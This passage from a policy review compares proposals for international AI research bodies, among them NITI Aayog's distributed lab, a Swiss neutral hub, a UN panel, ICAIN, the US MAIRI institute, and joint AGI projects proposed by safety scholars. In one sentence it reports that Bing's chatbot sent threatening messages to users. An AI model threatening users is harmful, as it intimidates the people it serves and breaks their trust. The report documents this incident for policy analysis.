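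NITI Aayog proposed that governments share the cost with large companies, namely GAFAM (Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft) and China's BATX (Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi). NITI Aayog itself would coordinate the initial funding and arrange the mandate, staff and computers.

Marcus had feared that a handful of companies would own AI, and NITI Aayog asked those same companies to pay for the laboratory. They might have agreed to fund research on explaining AI systems' decisions and protecting customers' data, because every company needs these methods and loses little by sharing them. They might have been less willing to fund research on general AI, which some of them were already competing to build.

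An Indian coordinator would also have struggled to keep American and Chinese companies together. In June 2020, after Indian and Chinese soldiers died in a border clash, India banned 59 Chinese apps, including products from all four BATX companies.

NITI Aayog based India's claim to leadership on the country's climate diplomacy, especially the International Solar Alliance, a treaty body India had founded with France. It also argued that India's size and variety made it the best place to test AI meant for everyone. The alliance was a reasonable credential for bringing governments together, but it promotes solar power and does not run a large laboratory. NITI Aayog also admitted that Indian AI research was "still in its infancy", although the number of papers had grown tenfold in a decade, to 3,301 in 2016.

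In the strategy's introduction, NITI Aayog explains that it deliberately left out details of execution and cost because they needed wider consultation. The strategy gives no cost for the worldwide laboratory, but it does for the national centres it proposes. Each basic research centre would get 500 million to 1 billion rupees (about $7 million to $15 million at the time). Each applied centre would get 2 billion to 5 billion rupees (about $30 million to $75 million) for its first five years.

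The World Economic Forum's *India is a latecomer to AI*, an opinion piece that welcomed the strategy, misdescribes the CERN for AI as an umbrella organisation that would direct research and run "moonshot" projects. NITI Aayog assigned these jobs to other bodies. Its umbrella organisation would follow British and Singaporean models, and a company modelled on DARPA, the American military's research agency, would run the moonshots.

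### Why the Indian laboratory needed no central site

NITI Aayog proposed locating the laboratory "Nowhere and everywhere." It could spread across regions and countries because AI researchers had no equivalent of CERN's collider.

This argument works well for people and software. The approach also avoids a contest between governments over the site and doesn't require researchers from poorer countries to move to a rich one. But large computers have a location, and the government there can decide who may use them.

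Within India, NITI Aayog proposed AIRAWAT, a cloud computing platform that all of the country's new centres would share, modelled on a Japanese AI supercomputer. Sharing the platform would reduce costs while keeping Indian data secure. A worldwide laboratory that trained large models would have needed similar machines, and every member would have wanted its own data kept secure too. The strategy does not discuss where the laboratory's machines would be located or who would control them.

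A laboratory without a site also needs strong management. NITI Aayog cited a government report that found Indian academics working separately, usually in small teams, and poorly prepared for large projects. Researchers who stay at their own universities can easily keep working this way unless somebody has the money and authority to organise joint work. NITI Aayog offered to organise it at the start but did not say who would take over.

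### What India built afterwards

In September 2018 NITI Aayog announced a centre in Bengaluru with the American chipmaker Intel and India's Tata Institute of Fundamental Research. It was to be a model for the applied centres in the strategy and would work on healthcare, agriculture and transport. It was an Indian project with a foreign company as a partner, although its official name included "International".

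In 2019 NITI Aayog sought about 75 billion rupees (just over $1 billion) for AIRAWAT and the national centres. The electronics ministry was planning its own AI programme, and the two disagreed over who should be in charge. NITI Aayog was poorly placed to coordinate a worldwide laboratory because it could not secure control of AI policy within its own government.

In June 2020, India became a founding member of the Global Partnership on AI, an international body that France and Canada had initiated. The partnership brought experts together for reports and small projects and had no laboratory. India later installed the AIRAWAT supercomputer at a government computing centre in Pune, and in 2023 it ranked 75th on the TOP500 list of the world's fastest.

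Large-scale funding came in March 2024, when India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission with a budget of about 104 billion rupees over five years, or roughly $250 million a year. This is somewhat less than Germany pays to CERN. The mission subsidises graphics chips for Indian researchers and start-ups and supports Indian language models. India could therefore raise about as much as a leading member of a pooled laboratory would contribute, but it spent the money on a domestic programme.

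### Fischer and Wenger's neutral hub

Fischer and Wenger wrote nine months after NITI Aayog and were more worried about conflict than it had been. A few American and Chinese companies had most of the data, computers and leading researchers. Governments increasingly treated AI as a strategic resource, and some were considering limits on exports and foreign investment. Smaller countries risked depending on these companies economically and on the great powers politically.

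They proposed a laboratory with four main functions:

- Basic research. The hub would attract leading scientists from around the world and cover many approaches to AI, including alternatives to deep learning and ideas from neuroscience.
- Study of risks. Computer scientists would work with researchers from the humanities and social sciences on technical safety, on the transparency of automated decisions, and on AI's effects on society.
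- Norms. The hub's researchers would help to develop good practices and advise the bodies that govern AI, so that a few powerful actors could not write the rules alone.
- Training. Master's and doctoral students would spend part of their education at the hub and take what they had learned to other organisations.

The hub could also set up temporary branches in other regions, where local experts would develop AI for local problems. This would have given poorer members a reason to join besides the chance to send students abroad.

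Any state could become a member, but Fischer and Wenger expected a "coalition of the willing" to start the project. They insisted that the first members come from several regions, because other countries might stay away from a hub that looked like one region's attempt to become more competitive. The European plans were fairly open to that criticism. Members would pay according to their wealth and could contribute in kind, for example with equipment or staff. The hub would give them infrastructure that none could provide alone.

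Fischer and Wenger suggested linking the hub to the United Nations as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is. The hub would be autonomous but have a cooperation agreement with the UN, and would report regularly to the General Assembly and the Security Council. The legal form makes sense, but the two organisations would do very different work. The Security Council has a clear interest in the findings of IAEA inspectors, who check whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons, whereas the hub would have no inspectors and no rules to enforce.

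Fischer and Wenger had thought much more than NITI Aayog about how to recruit governments. But they did not estimate the hub's cost either, or say how many researchers it would employ. Like CLAIRE, their proposal covered all of AI instead of one specific goal.

### Whether shared research would slow a race

Fischer and Wenger's main safety argument is that governments and companies have a reason to hurry if they believe that whoever moves first in an important area will gain an advantage. They then put immature systems into use, which leads to accidents and social harm. In a shorter article for Diplomatic Courier in June 2019, Fischer and Wenger added that machine learning systems lacked robustness and could cause accidents that their designers had not foreseen, so companies had to choose between releasing a system quickly and making it safe.

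Events in early 2023 support this part of the argument. Within about ten weeks of ChatGPT's release, Google announced a rival chatbot, Bard, and Microsoft added one to its search engine, Bing. Google's first advertisement for Bard contained a factual error about a space telescope. Bing's chatbot sent threatening messages to some users, and Microsoft soon limited the length of conversations. However, these races were between companies, and states had little to do with them.

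It is much less clear that shared basic research would have helped. All three chatbots used the transformer, which Google had already published, and companies raced to turn it into products. If the hub had published another advance like this, it would probably have given them something else to race with. It might also have helped weaker competitors catch up, which can make a leader move faster.

Research on risks could have done more good. If the hub had found faster and cheaper ways to test a system or make it robust, careful developers would have fallen less far behind careless ones. This could have worked even if the leading companies and their governments never joined, as long as they could read the results. Fischer and Wenger were ambiguous about whether non-members would have access. They wanted to treat AI as a "global good" but promised the hub's results to member states.

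They also hoped that scientific cooperation would build trust between governments, and gave CERN and the International Space Station as examples. CERN is weak evidence because it avoids military work, whereas the hub would have worked on the technology the great powers were competing over. Americans and Russians have lived together on the space station since 2000, but relations between their governments have still become much worse. China has never been a partner in the station, and American law has restricted NASA's cooperation with China since 2011.

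A neutral hub would have given Chinese and American researchers a place to discuss accidents and get to know each other, which can help in a crisis. But Fischer and Wenger expected like-minded states to start the hub, and these would probably not have included both the United States and China. The hub would then have had to influence the AI race from outside, mainly through its safety research and advice on norms.

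### The case for Switzerland

Fischer and Wenger thought Switzerland was a natural host because it was neutral and stable, had a large UN presence and did not belong to the EU. It had also worked to keep military research out of CERN. ETH Zurich and EPFL, the federal technical university in Lausanne, already had strong AI groups, and several large technology companies had offices in the country.

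They were open about what Switzerland would gain. The hub would connect Swiss researchers with an international network, promote the country as a place for innovation, and offer leading scientists an alternative to Silicon Valley. These aims are hard to reconcile with their warning about projects that look like a bid for competitiveness. Governments in Africa or South America could also have feared losing their best researchers to the host country, a problem CLAIRE's hub also faced in Europe. The branches and visiting students would only partly solve this problem.

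Switzerland's independence would have helped it host a laboratory for the whole world, but being outside the EU became a disadvantage because the plan getting political support was European. After the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, the Swiss communications ministry told Swissinfo that there were no concrete discussions about joining or hosting the EU's planned "CERN for AI". Andrea Rizzoli, who directs an AI institute in Lugano, feared that the EU might shut Switzerland out of its AI projects for geopolitical reasons, since it already excluded non-members from some strategic fields.

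### A scientific panel instead of a laboratory

In October 2019 the Swiss foreign-policy think tank foraus published *Making Sense of Artificial Intelligence*. In it, Kohler, Oberholzer and Zahn (2019) proposed a UN scientific panel, which would be cheaper than a laboratory. They modelled it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses published research and does none of its own. They cited Fischer and Wenger's plan among the calls for an AI laboratory and thanked Fischer for her comments.

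Kohler and colleagues started from what governments did not know. Companies and international bodies had published many ethical principles, but few were specific enough to change behaviour. Nobody systematically tracked basic facts such as where the world's computing capacity was and how it was growing. Governments also had no forum where Western, Chinese and developing-country experts could form a shared picture of where AI was going.

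The panel would have three working groups. One would monitor and forecast what AI could do, another would study its effects on society, and a third would review which policies worked. Governments would nominate the scientists, as they do for the IPCC, while companies and civil society could observe and submit material. Richer states would pay for travel and training so that poorer ones could take part.

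Kohler and colleagues had two reasons for keeping original research out of the panel. An organisation with so many members from different backgrounds can be slow, and they worried that politics would affect its choices. A central body that steers research can also lock scientists into existing ideas. This second risk also applies to Fischer and Wenger's hub, although their plan to cover many approaches would have reduced it. Kohler and colleagues still recommended exploring a separate, leaner research body within the UN, which would also advise governments that lacked their own experts.

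They wanted the panel to work differently from the IPCC. IPCC reports take five to seven years, which is far too long for AI, so the panel would work faster and issue special reports on unexpected progress. Another group would look for warning signs of "transformative" AI. The IPCC also works by consensus, which they thought had led it to play down extreme risks, so they preferred a qualified majority, with scientific disagreements set out in the reports.

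France and Canada had already proposed an international panel on AI in December 2018. Six of the seven G7 digital ministers endorsed it in May 2019, but the G7 leaders did not launch it that summer, possibly because of American opposition. The panel later became the Global Partnership on AI. Kohler and colleagues wanted Switzerland to push the partnership towards becoming an IPCC for AI and to offer to host its secretariat in Geneva. The secretariat went to the OECD in Paris instead.

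The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members summarise existing research, as Kohler and colleagues had recommended, but they serve in a personal capacity and the UN secretary-general proposes them after an open call. The panel grew out of the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024, and there is no good evidence that the foraus paper influenced it. The same resolution created a regular meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026) reported on the first meeting, held in Geneva in July 2026.

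Such a panel is much easier to create than a laboratory because its scientists keep their existing jobs and it needs no large computers. It can tell governments that a system is unsafe or that progress is speeding up, but it cannot train a model, develop a new safety technique or give a researcher in a poor country access to a supercomputer.

### The International Computation and AI Network

The Swiss foreign ministry and its partners launched the International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN) at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024 to provide access to supercomputers. The other founders are ETH Zurich, EPFL, the Swiss and Finnish national computing centres, ELLIS, and Data Science Africa, which connects and trains African data scientists (ETH Zurich, 2024).

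ICAIN looks like a descendant of Fischer and Wenger's hub. It is linked to their university, has Swiss diplomats behind it, and aims to spread the benefits of AI. At a July 2025 session recorded in Digital Watch's *Democratizing AI* (2025), Mary-Anne Hartley, a professor who works on medical AI, compared ICAIN to a "CERN for AI". ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) repeats the description.

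According to RegHorizon's *Katharina Frey*, a profile of the Swiss diplomat who led the work, ICAIN came out of the Swiss Call for Trust and Transparency in AI. Frey had started that initiative with ETH Zurich to bring companies, academics and diplomats together on practical problems. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Swiss Confederation at the heart of an initiative for global access* (2024) places ICAIN within the government's digital foreign policy and does not mention the 2019 proposal. People at ETH may well have remembered the hub, but a shared university and some shared aims do not prove that it led to ICAIN.

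The two also have very different designs.

| | Fischer and Wenger's hub | ICAIN |
|---|---|---|
| Members | States | Research institutions, computing centres and the Swiss foreign ministry |
| Research | Its own basic research, with partner laboratories | Projects that researchers propose |
| Site | A laboratory in Switzerland, with possible branches | A network using computers in several places |
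| Resources | Contributions scaled to national wealth | Computing time, expertise and money from partners |
| Link to the UN | A formal agreement and regular reports | Joint projects with UN bodies |

ICAIN's design is closer to the laboratory without a physical site that NITI Aayog proposed. Researchers apply with a project and receive only the resources they could not otherwise get. They must make their results public and be open about their models and training data. The founders could offer time on two of Europe's most powerful supercomputers, Alps in Switzerland and LUMI in Finland. This addresses a shortage of computing power for researchers in places such as Kampala, who may have excellent ideas but no machine to test them on.

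The first projects, with Data Science Africa, aimed to help farmers cope with climate change. By July 2025 the network was working on climate and agriculture, health and humanitarian action, and education. A Kenyan professor was working on weather prediction, and a Ugandan professor on detecting plant diseases. Hartley's group was developing Meditron, a medical language model, and, with the International Committee of the Red Cross, a second model for international humanitarian law.

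It is unclear how much of this ICAIN made possible, since EPFL researchers had released the first Meditron in November 2023, before the network's launch. Hartley gave a better example, saying that ICAIN had led to a new collaboration between her laboratory and one at ETH Zurich. She also said that many people were working out of goodwill and that funding was the main obstacle to growth. ICAIN's founders had planned to secure its financing in 2024.

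By 2026 Frey was the network's executive director at ETH Zurich, according to the World Economic Forum's *Katharina Frey*. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *How Switzerland became a global hub for artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the network as a platform that helps governments, international organisations and researchers build and run AI systems on their own terms. It also connects the Swiss AI Initiative, a national programme with more than 800 researchers, to the UN and other international bodies.

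One result that year was a framework for testing whether language models are safe and reliable, which EPFL (2026) announced. One of EPFL's laboratories had developed it with the UN's computing centre after ICAIN brought the two together. The collaboration is a small version of the second function of Fischer and Wenger's hub, and it did not need a treaty or a new building.

India and Switzerland are now discussing some of these problems together. Officials and researchers from both countries met in Bengaluru in early December 2026 to prepare for the next global AI summit, which Switzerland will host in Geneva in 2027. India hosted one in New Delhi in February 2026. According to IANS's *India, Switzerland look at closer ties on AI infrastructure* (2026), they discussed access to computing, data sharing, AI for science and the energy use of data centres. India could offer engineers, varied datasets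 and experience with large public digital systems, and Switzerland could offer research and computers. The areas of cooperation they identified did not include a joint laboratory.

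## American proposals for a research institute shared among democracies

In March 2021, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) proposed a Multilateral AI Research Institute (MAIRI) for the United States and like-minded countries, partly to help them compete with China. Congress had created the commission in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. By contrast, NITI Aayog wanted Chinese technology companies to help pay for its worldwide laboratory, and Fischer and Wenger wanted theirs to admit any state.

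### The commission's plan

NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations*, from October 2020, already contained a "Blueprint for AI Cooperation" with allies and a strategy for working through several international groups at once.

*A Favorable International Technology Order*, the foreign policy chapter of NSCAI's final report, justified MAIRI by arguing that the United States could not counter the ambitions of authoritarian rivals alone. The commissioners worried that Western companies would lose market share, that countries relying on Chinese digital infrastructure would come under Chinese influence, and that cheap digital tools would help governments repress their citizens. They wanted allies to form a coalition that would coordinate technical standards, export controls, data sharing and research. MAIRI would support the coalition by developing AI that protected privacy and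 served democratic values, and would also work on problems that companies neglected.

The National Science Foundation, which funds much of American university research, would lead the institute, and other departments could take part. The United States would pay the start-up costs, including the cost of acquiring a building in the country. Members would follow common principles of research integrity and use computers they all trusted. The commissioners also wanted to bring in foreign researchers on existing American visas, because they saw "no substitute for shoulder-to-shoulder research".

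The American site made the plan easier to defend in Congress but harder in Europe. ELLIS and CLAIRE had complained that European researchers were leaving for the United States, and MAIRI would have asked European governments to help pay for another American institution that could recruit those researchers. CERN's founders had avoided a similar problem by choosing a new international site over an existing national centre.

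MAIRI's proposed budget was very small. NSCAI's *Funding Recommendation Table* recommends $12.15 million a year for it from 2022 to 2027, with $10 million for research and staff, $2 million for infrastructure and $150,000 for administration. A shared cloud computing service for researchers in allied countries would cost another $11.3 million a year. Together that is less than 2% of what CERN's members contribute. The commission also wanted $8 billion a year for military AI research and $1 billion a year to finance digital infrastructure in other countries. The MAIRI figures were initial estimates of the American share only, but even if allies had contributed twice as much again, MAIRI would have had about a twentieth of CERN's income.

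### Stanford's blueprint

In May 2022 Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues wrote *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research* for Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The paper set out how MAIRI could operate. Christie Lawrence had worked on the original recommendation at the commission, so the paper was not an independent assessment of it. She had also written about transatlantic AI cooperation for Harvard's Belfer Center, which published a paper on the subject in August 2020.

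Zhang and colleagues gave CERN as an example of what countries can achieve together, but considered anything that large beyond MAIRI's scope. They also mentioned LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, whose data more than 1,000 scientists from 18 countries have analysed. For ordinary research, they cited a study of publications from ten countries between 2010 and 2019. Papers with authors in several countries were more likely to be highly cited, especially those with authors in at least four. This is weaker evidence for collaboration than it looks, since strong researchers probably find foreign partners more easily, and a paper with authors in four countries has more people to publicise it.

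The practical case for the Multilateral AI Research Institute (MAIRI) was better. Researchers seeking foreign partners may not know whom to approach, especially in the United States, where dozens of agencies fund research. Once they find a partner, they have to settle who owns the results and whether data can cross borders. MAIRI's members would agree on default terms at the outset, so each new project could start sooner.

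Zhang and colleagues compared three kinds of organisation that the American government already supported.

| Model | Example | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF research centre | National AI Research Institutes, with up to $4 million a year each | Quick to set up; flexible about partners | Small budgets |
| Federally funded research and development centre | SLAC, a physics laboratory run by Stanford, with $1.73 billion over five years | Large and stable funding | Slow to set up; the US government is the main client |
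| Binational foundation | US–Israel Binational Science Foundation | Equal control by both countries; low overheads | Mainly gives grants; its endowment has not grown since 1984 |

MAIRI's proponents recommended the NSF centre, mainly because it could be set up quickly. Most of the 18 national AI institutes that NSF had announced in 2020 and 2021 were already operating. They thought that later the government could consider turning MAIRI into a federally funded centre like SLAC, and members should seriously consider an endowment.

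The options did not include an intergovernmental organisation like CERN or EMBL. Doing without one would have saved years of negotiation and ratification, but made the institute less permanent. NSF funds its AI institutes for five years at a time, with a competition for renewal. The suggested second stage, a federally funded centre, was also a poor fit for a multilateral laboratory. Zhang and colleagues wrote that the US government would always be such a centre's primary client, and that foreign researchers might not be allowed to see some of its data. They proposed giving researchers different levels of access, which would have made members unequal.

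Zhang and colleagues wanted to put MAIRI in an established American university because a university would already have buildings, administrators and experts in many fields. Stanford would have been an obvious candidate. The institute could rent computing power from commercial cloud companies at first and build its own machines later. It would have a permanent laboratory and also offer short residencies, workshops and fellowships like those of the Banff International Research Station, a mathematics centre in Canada funded by the American, Canadian and Mexican governments. Researchers who could not move to the United States could take part remotely.

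The laboratory would do basic research, for example on learning from much less data, and applied research on problems such as earthquake prediction and cheaper medical diagnosis. It would also study how AI affects society and how to govern it. Zhang and colleagues left the detailed agenda to the members, but expected early projects to build on existing efforts such as an American and British prize for privacy-enhancing technologies. These technologies let researchers learn from sensitive data without seeing all of it. For example, hospitals in several countries could train a diagnostic model together without sharing their patients' records.

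That would have been a good first project, because it needs data from several countries and each of them gains from a model that works for a more varied population. But it was only one item in a programme almost as broad as CLAIRE's, and the institute would have had a far smaller budget.

### Who could join

Under the Stanford plan, the American government would choose the first members. Zhang and colleagues named nine countries that already cooperated closely with the United States: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They did not recommend these nine, but they advised starting with a small group because consulting too many governments would slow the negotiations. They also advised choosing partners more for their commitment to the institute and its values than for their expertise in a particular kind of AI.

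Each member would sign a founding agreement and contribute according to its resources, either in money or in kind, such as hardware, datasets and staff. The agreement would cover intellectual property, privacy, data sharing, security and the principles for choosing research. Members would set broad priorities through a governing body, and the United States would name its chair, at least at first. An independent academic committee would choose projects, and governments would have no power to approve or reject results.

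Zhang and colleagues did not propose the intellectual property rules themselves. Members would still have had to decide, for example, whether a company that helped pay for a project could patent the results. Setting the rules once is more efficient than negotiating them for every project, but it does not reduce the disagreement, and a dispute over one clause could have delayed the whole institute.

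The case for admitting only like-minded governments was partly practical, since countries with similar laws and values should find it easier to agree on such rules and to trust each other with data and equipment. It was also political, because Zhang and colleagues thought AI without safeguards was spreading surveillance and discrimination, and that democracies had to show that technology built around privacy and accountability could be just as powerful and profitable. An institute with a common position could speak for its members when other countries were setting norms.

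The practical argument is only partly convincing, because democracies disagree about privacy too. In July 2020 the EU's highest court struck down the main agreement for transferring personal data to American companies, over concerns about American surveillance. MAIRI's members would have had to work around the same conflict. Privacy-enhancing technologies might have helped, but developing them was one of the institute's intended tasks.

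The political argument depends on what happens outside the laboratory. A government that buys Chinese cameras because they are cheap or come with a loan will not change its mind because a journal publishes a better algorithm. The commission seems to have understood this, since it wanted to spend much more on development finance than on MAIRI.

It was also unclear which countries counted as like-minded. The commission warned that democracies could become less democratic, and the Stanford outline of the founding agreement includes criteria for membership but no procedure for removing a member that stops meeting them.

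### Joint projects without an institute

Brookings' *Strengthening International Cooperation on AI* (2021) took a looser approach. The Washington think tank wrote it with the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels, which had published Renda's earlier report. The 2021 report came out of discussions with officials from Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. One party has governed Singapore since 1959, so this group was united more by willingness to cooperate than by a strict test of democracy.

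The two think tanks recommended joint research on global challenges such as climate change and disease, alongside cooperation on standards and regulation. Governments could start a joint project without agreeing on a permanent institute or a host country, and could use it to find out where their data rules conflicted. Zhang and colleagues similarly hoped that MAIRI's projects would help members resolve their differences through practical work.

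Neither approach would have matched corporate spending on AI. According to Brookings, corporate investment in AI reportedly reached $60 billion worldwide in 2020, more than 2,500 times the annual US spending the commission proposed for MAIRI and its cloud. Public funding on this scale was too small to determine which countries led in AI, but it could pay for research that companies had little reason to do.

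### Sharing research while competing with China

MAIRI was meant to share research openly and help democracies stay ahead of China. Zhang and colleagues mostly chose openness when these aims conflicted. They expected the research to be largely unclassified, so scientists would not need American security clearances. Instead, researchers would disclose more about their backgrounds and affiliations, go through some screening depending on the project, and work on approved computers. The founding principles would include transparency and open data, with adequate cybersecurity.

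These precautions control who can enter the laboratory and use its machines, but they do little to limit what rivals can learn from its publications. One of the Stanford examples of basic research was a model design that accounts for long-range dependencies, such as the link between a name and a pronoun many pages later. A better design would be useful to a Chinese company or an army as well as to a hospital in a member country. Chinese researchers could read about it as soon as MAIRI published it, but if MAIRI kept it secret, the institute would lose much of its appeal to academics, who build their careers on publications.

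Members would still have had some advantages over outsiders, including access to the computers, training for young researchers and the know-how people pick up by working together. These benefits would have been modest for an institute of this size. Excluding China probably mattered more for winning votes in Congress than for keeping technology from China.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI, 2021) wanted to protect American research from foreign exploitation without hindering the open research environment that it considered one of the country's strengths. NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* (2021) also proposed a separate dialogue with China on science and technology, led by the State Department, within a strategy that relied on democratic allies. American and Chinese diplomats could then discuss problems without their scientists sharing a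 laboratory.

But many American and Chinese scientists were already working together. Stanford's AI Index, an annual report that Daniel Zhang managed, found in 2022 that the two countries collaborated on more AI publications than any other pair, and that the number had grown fivefold since 2010. MAIRI was meant to improve international research, and although it would not have stopped this work, it would have left out the pair of countries that collaborated most.

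Governments could also restrict cooperation by topic instead of by country. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Philip Torr, Yoshua Bengio, Robert Trager and others, argues that the risks and benefits of working with a rival depend on the area of research, and that ways of verifying what other countries are doing with AI are one of the more suitable areas. A laboratory that followed this approach could invite Chinese researchers to work on verification and reserve more sensitive projects for allies. But it would have to predict which methods were sensitive, which is difficult in basic research. The MAIRI proposals avoided this problem by restricting cooperation by country, but that also ruled out harmless and useful projects with the excluded countries.

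### What the United States did instead

Congress never funded MAIRI, and the institute does not exist as of 2026. The State Department did open a bureau for cyberspace and digital policy in 2022, similar to one the commission had recommended. The department could do this without negotiating a budget or membership rules with other governments.

The United States also carried out parts of the idea without an institute. In January 2023 it agreed to conduct joint AI research with the European Commission on extreme weather, emergency response, health, electricity grids and farming. They planned to build models together while keeping their data at home. Later that year NSF and agencies in Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom jointly funded research centres on climate change and clean energy. In November 2024 government AI safety institutes from several countries formed a network to work on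 testing advanced models. Its members included Kenya and Singapore but not China. These efforts are closer to the joint projects that Brookings and its partner recommended than to a shared laboratory.

The U.S. Congress has continued to consider international research in general terms. One section of a 2024 bill would have required support for bilateral and multilateral AI research, but the bill did not become law. Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell followed with the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, which would support AI research and set up standards and evaluation tools.

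Since January 2024, NSF has run a domestic pilot that gives American researchers computing power, datasets and software. It entered its second year without permanent status, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Renew Their Push to Codify NAIRR*, and a group of senators reintroduced the bill to make it permanent. A similar resource in which foreign governments had a say would probably have been harder to get through Congress.

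By 2026 the American government was putting more effort into selling AI to its partners. At the New Delhi summit that February, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios presented an export programme that, according to the Atlantic Council, would combine American technology with products from partner countries' leading AI companies. The programme offers financing, and a new branch of the Peace Corps would help foreign public services use AI. It gives partners access to American systems but no vote on a common research agenda.

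MAIRI would also have been vulnerable to changes in American policy that its other members could not control. In May 2025 the State Department stopped scheduling interviews for new exchange visas, including the J visa that the commission had wanted visiting researchers to use. It resumed about three weeks later. The same year the White House proposed cutting NSF's budget by more than half, although Congress did not agree to a cut on that scale.

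Some researchers have since looked for a coalition that depends less on the United States. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes that "bridge powers", countries that would otherwise rely on American or Chinese systems, develop AI together. It uses CERN as a precedent. Holger Hoos was among the experts involved. Such a group would have no American money, but it could choose its own site and visa rules.

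## Proposals from AI safety scholars for a joint AGI project

Several researchers in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, saw the competition to build advanced AI as the danger, while MAIRI's supporters wanted democracies to stay ahead in it. The researchers considered a single international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. This joint project would replace the separate efforts of countries and companies. It could end the race only if its competitors joined it or stopped, whereas ELLIS, CLAIRE and MAIRI could each have worked alongside other laboratories.

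### Bostrom on collaboration

Nick Bostrom, then director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, discussed the idea in *Superintelligence*, his 2014 book about AI far more capable than any person. *Superintelligence 28*, an online reading group's guide to his pages on collaboration, summarises the argument. Bostrom feared the kind of race that Fischer and Wenger later described, in which competitors neglect safety to finish first. He expected collaboration to reduce this pressure, help teams share ideas about safety, and slow progress, giving people more time to respond.

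He also expected collaboration to spread the benefits more evenly, and thought governments might accept this more readily than one would expect. People value each additional sum of money less as they get richer, so a guaranteed share of an enormous gain can be worth more to them than a small chance of getting all of it. He noted that this might change if wealth could buy things people never tire of, such as extra years of life.

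Bostrom wanted collaboration to begin early, before anyone knew who would be ahead and so would lose by sharing. But few governments will negotiate over a technology they don't yet take seriously. He suggested starting with a "common good principle", under which people would develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. Because endorsing such a principle requires no sacrifice, it is easy to spread but also easy to abandon. A member of the reading group objected that everyone would support it until someone gained an advantage.

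Bostrom envisioned a project much more closed than CERN. He thought it might need to be almost completely isolated from the outside world, a level of security he considered barely feasible.

### Three papers from 2018

Three texts took up the idea in 2018, but only *Beyond MAD?*, by Anand Ramamoorthy and Roman Yampolskiy, proposed a joint project. Ramamoorthy worked at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who specialises in AI safety. The paper called for a special UN agency to build "the world's first and only AGI". Countries would contribute fairly, and the project would impose safety requirements at every level. All UN members would first ratify a "Benevolent AGI Treaty" that made the result a public good and banned anyone from monopolising it or turning it against others.

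One proposal took the International Space Station as its model, though its proponents admitted that an AGI project would need even better coordination. A bigger problem with the comparison is that the station's partners kept their own space programmes and other countries were free to build stations, whereas a project to build the only AGI needs some way to stop everyone else from building one.

Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy thought "our world" was not ready for their first plan, and their second plan for that case was a global watchdog that would track AGI programmes in governments and companies and have the legal authority to freeze dangerous ones. They thought governments were even less likely to agree to this than to the first plan, because it is easier to bring people together to build something than to create a body that forbids things. Yet the first plan also seems to depend on a watchdog,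 since somebody would have to enforce the treaty against countries or companies that built their own AGI.

Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, surveyed the idea without recommending it. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, led the Centre for the Governance of AI at Bostrom's institute, and his text is an agenda for researchers. He described four kinds of international body that might prevent or end an AI race:

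- An agency that sets safety standards.
- A body that also checks whether states comply and authorises sanctions against those that don't, like the World Trade Organization or the International Atomic Energy Agency.
- A body powerful enough to enforce cooperation itself.
- A global development regime with a monopoly on strategically important AI, sufficiently independent of the great powers.

Dafoe thought the standards agency was feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing. He did not say the same of the monopoly, the fullest form of the joint development project. He named it after the Atomic Development Authority, which American officials proposed in 1946 to own and run the dangerous parts of the world's nuclear industry. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it expected the Western majority at the UN to outvote it, and because the United States would have kept its bombs until the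 controls were working. Dafoe listed this failure among the cases researchers should study.

He also suggested six conditions that make international cooperation more likely, and thought AI did badly on four of them. States did not agree on what would count as compliance and could not easily verify it. They would be in serious danger if another state cheated, and they had strong reasons to cheat themselves. AI could do better on the other two conditions. States might have a strong shared interest in an agreement if governments came to see an unrestricted race as a threat to human survival, and they might trust each other because relations between China and the West were fairly cooperative compared with those in earlier arms races. Those relations have since become less cooperative, and in October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China.

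The third text, *Artificial General Intelligence*, is a white paper from a 2018 meeting held by the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that works on emerging technologies. The participants came from AI companies, universities and most of the main safety organisations. Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues doubted that a joint project would be enough, because a focus on the common good, as in a "CERN for AI", could help countries cooperate but might not outweigh their strong incentives to compete. Yampolskiy, one of the ten authors, also put his name to the proposal for a joint project.

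Much of their scepticism came from comparing AGI with nuclear weapons and space travel. Many people want the profits that AGI promises, whereas few want to start a nuclear war. Satellites can spot rocket sites and large nuclear plants, but a dangerous AI project may look like an ordinary one. Joint space projects also attract members because they can outspend anyone who stays outside. If a small group could build AGI cheaply, others would have less reason to join a coalition. Duettmann and colleagues thought this unlikely but possible, and it has become less likely since, because training a leading model now takes data centres that only the richest companies and countries can afford.

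They also doubted that Western governments could lead, because large institutions are slow, committees have a poor record of carrying out long plans, and governments had arguably pursued the wrong goals in the nuclear arms race. They advised starting with concrete, lower-stakes problems and building personal contacts between American and Chinese researchers.

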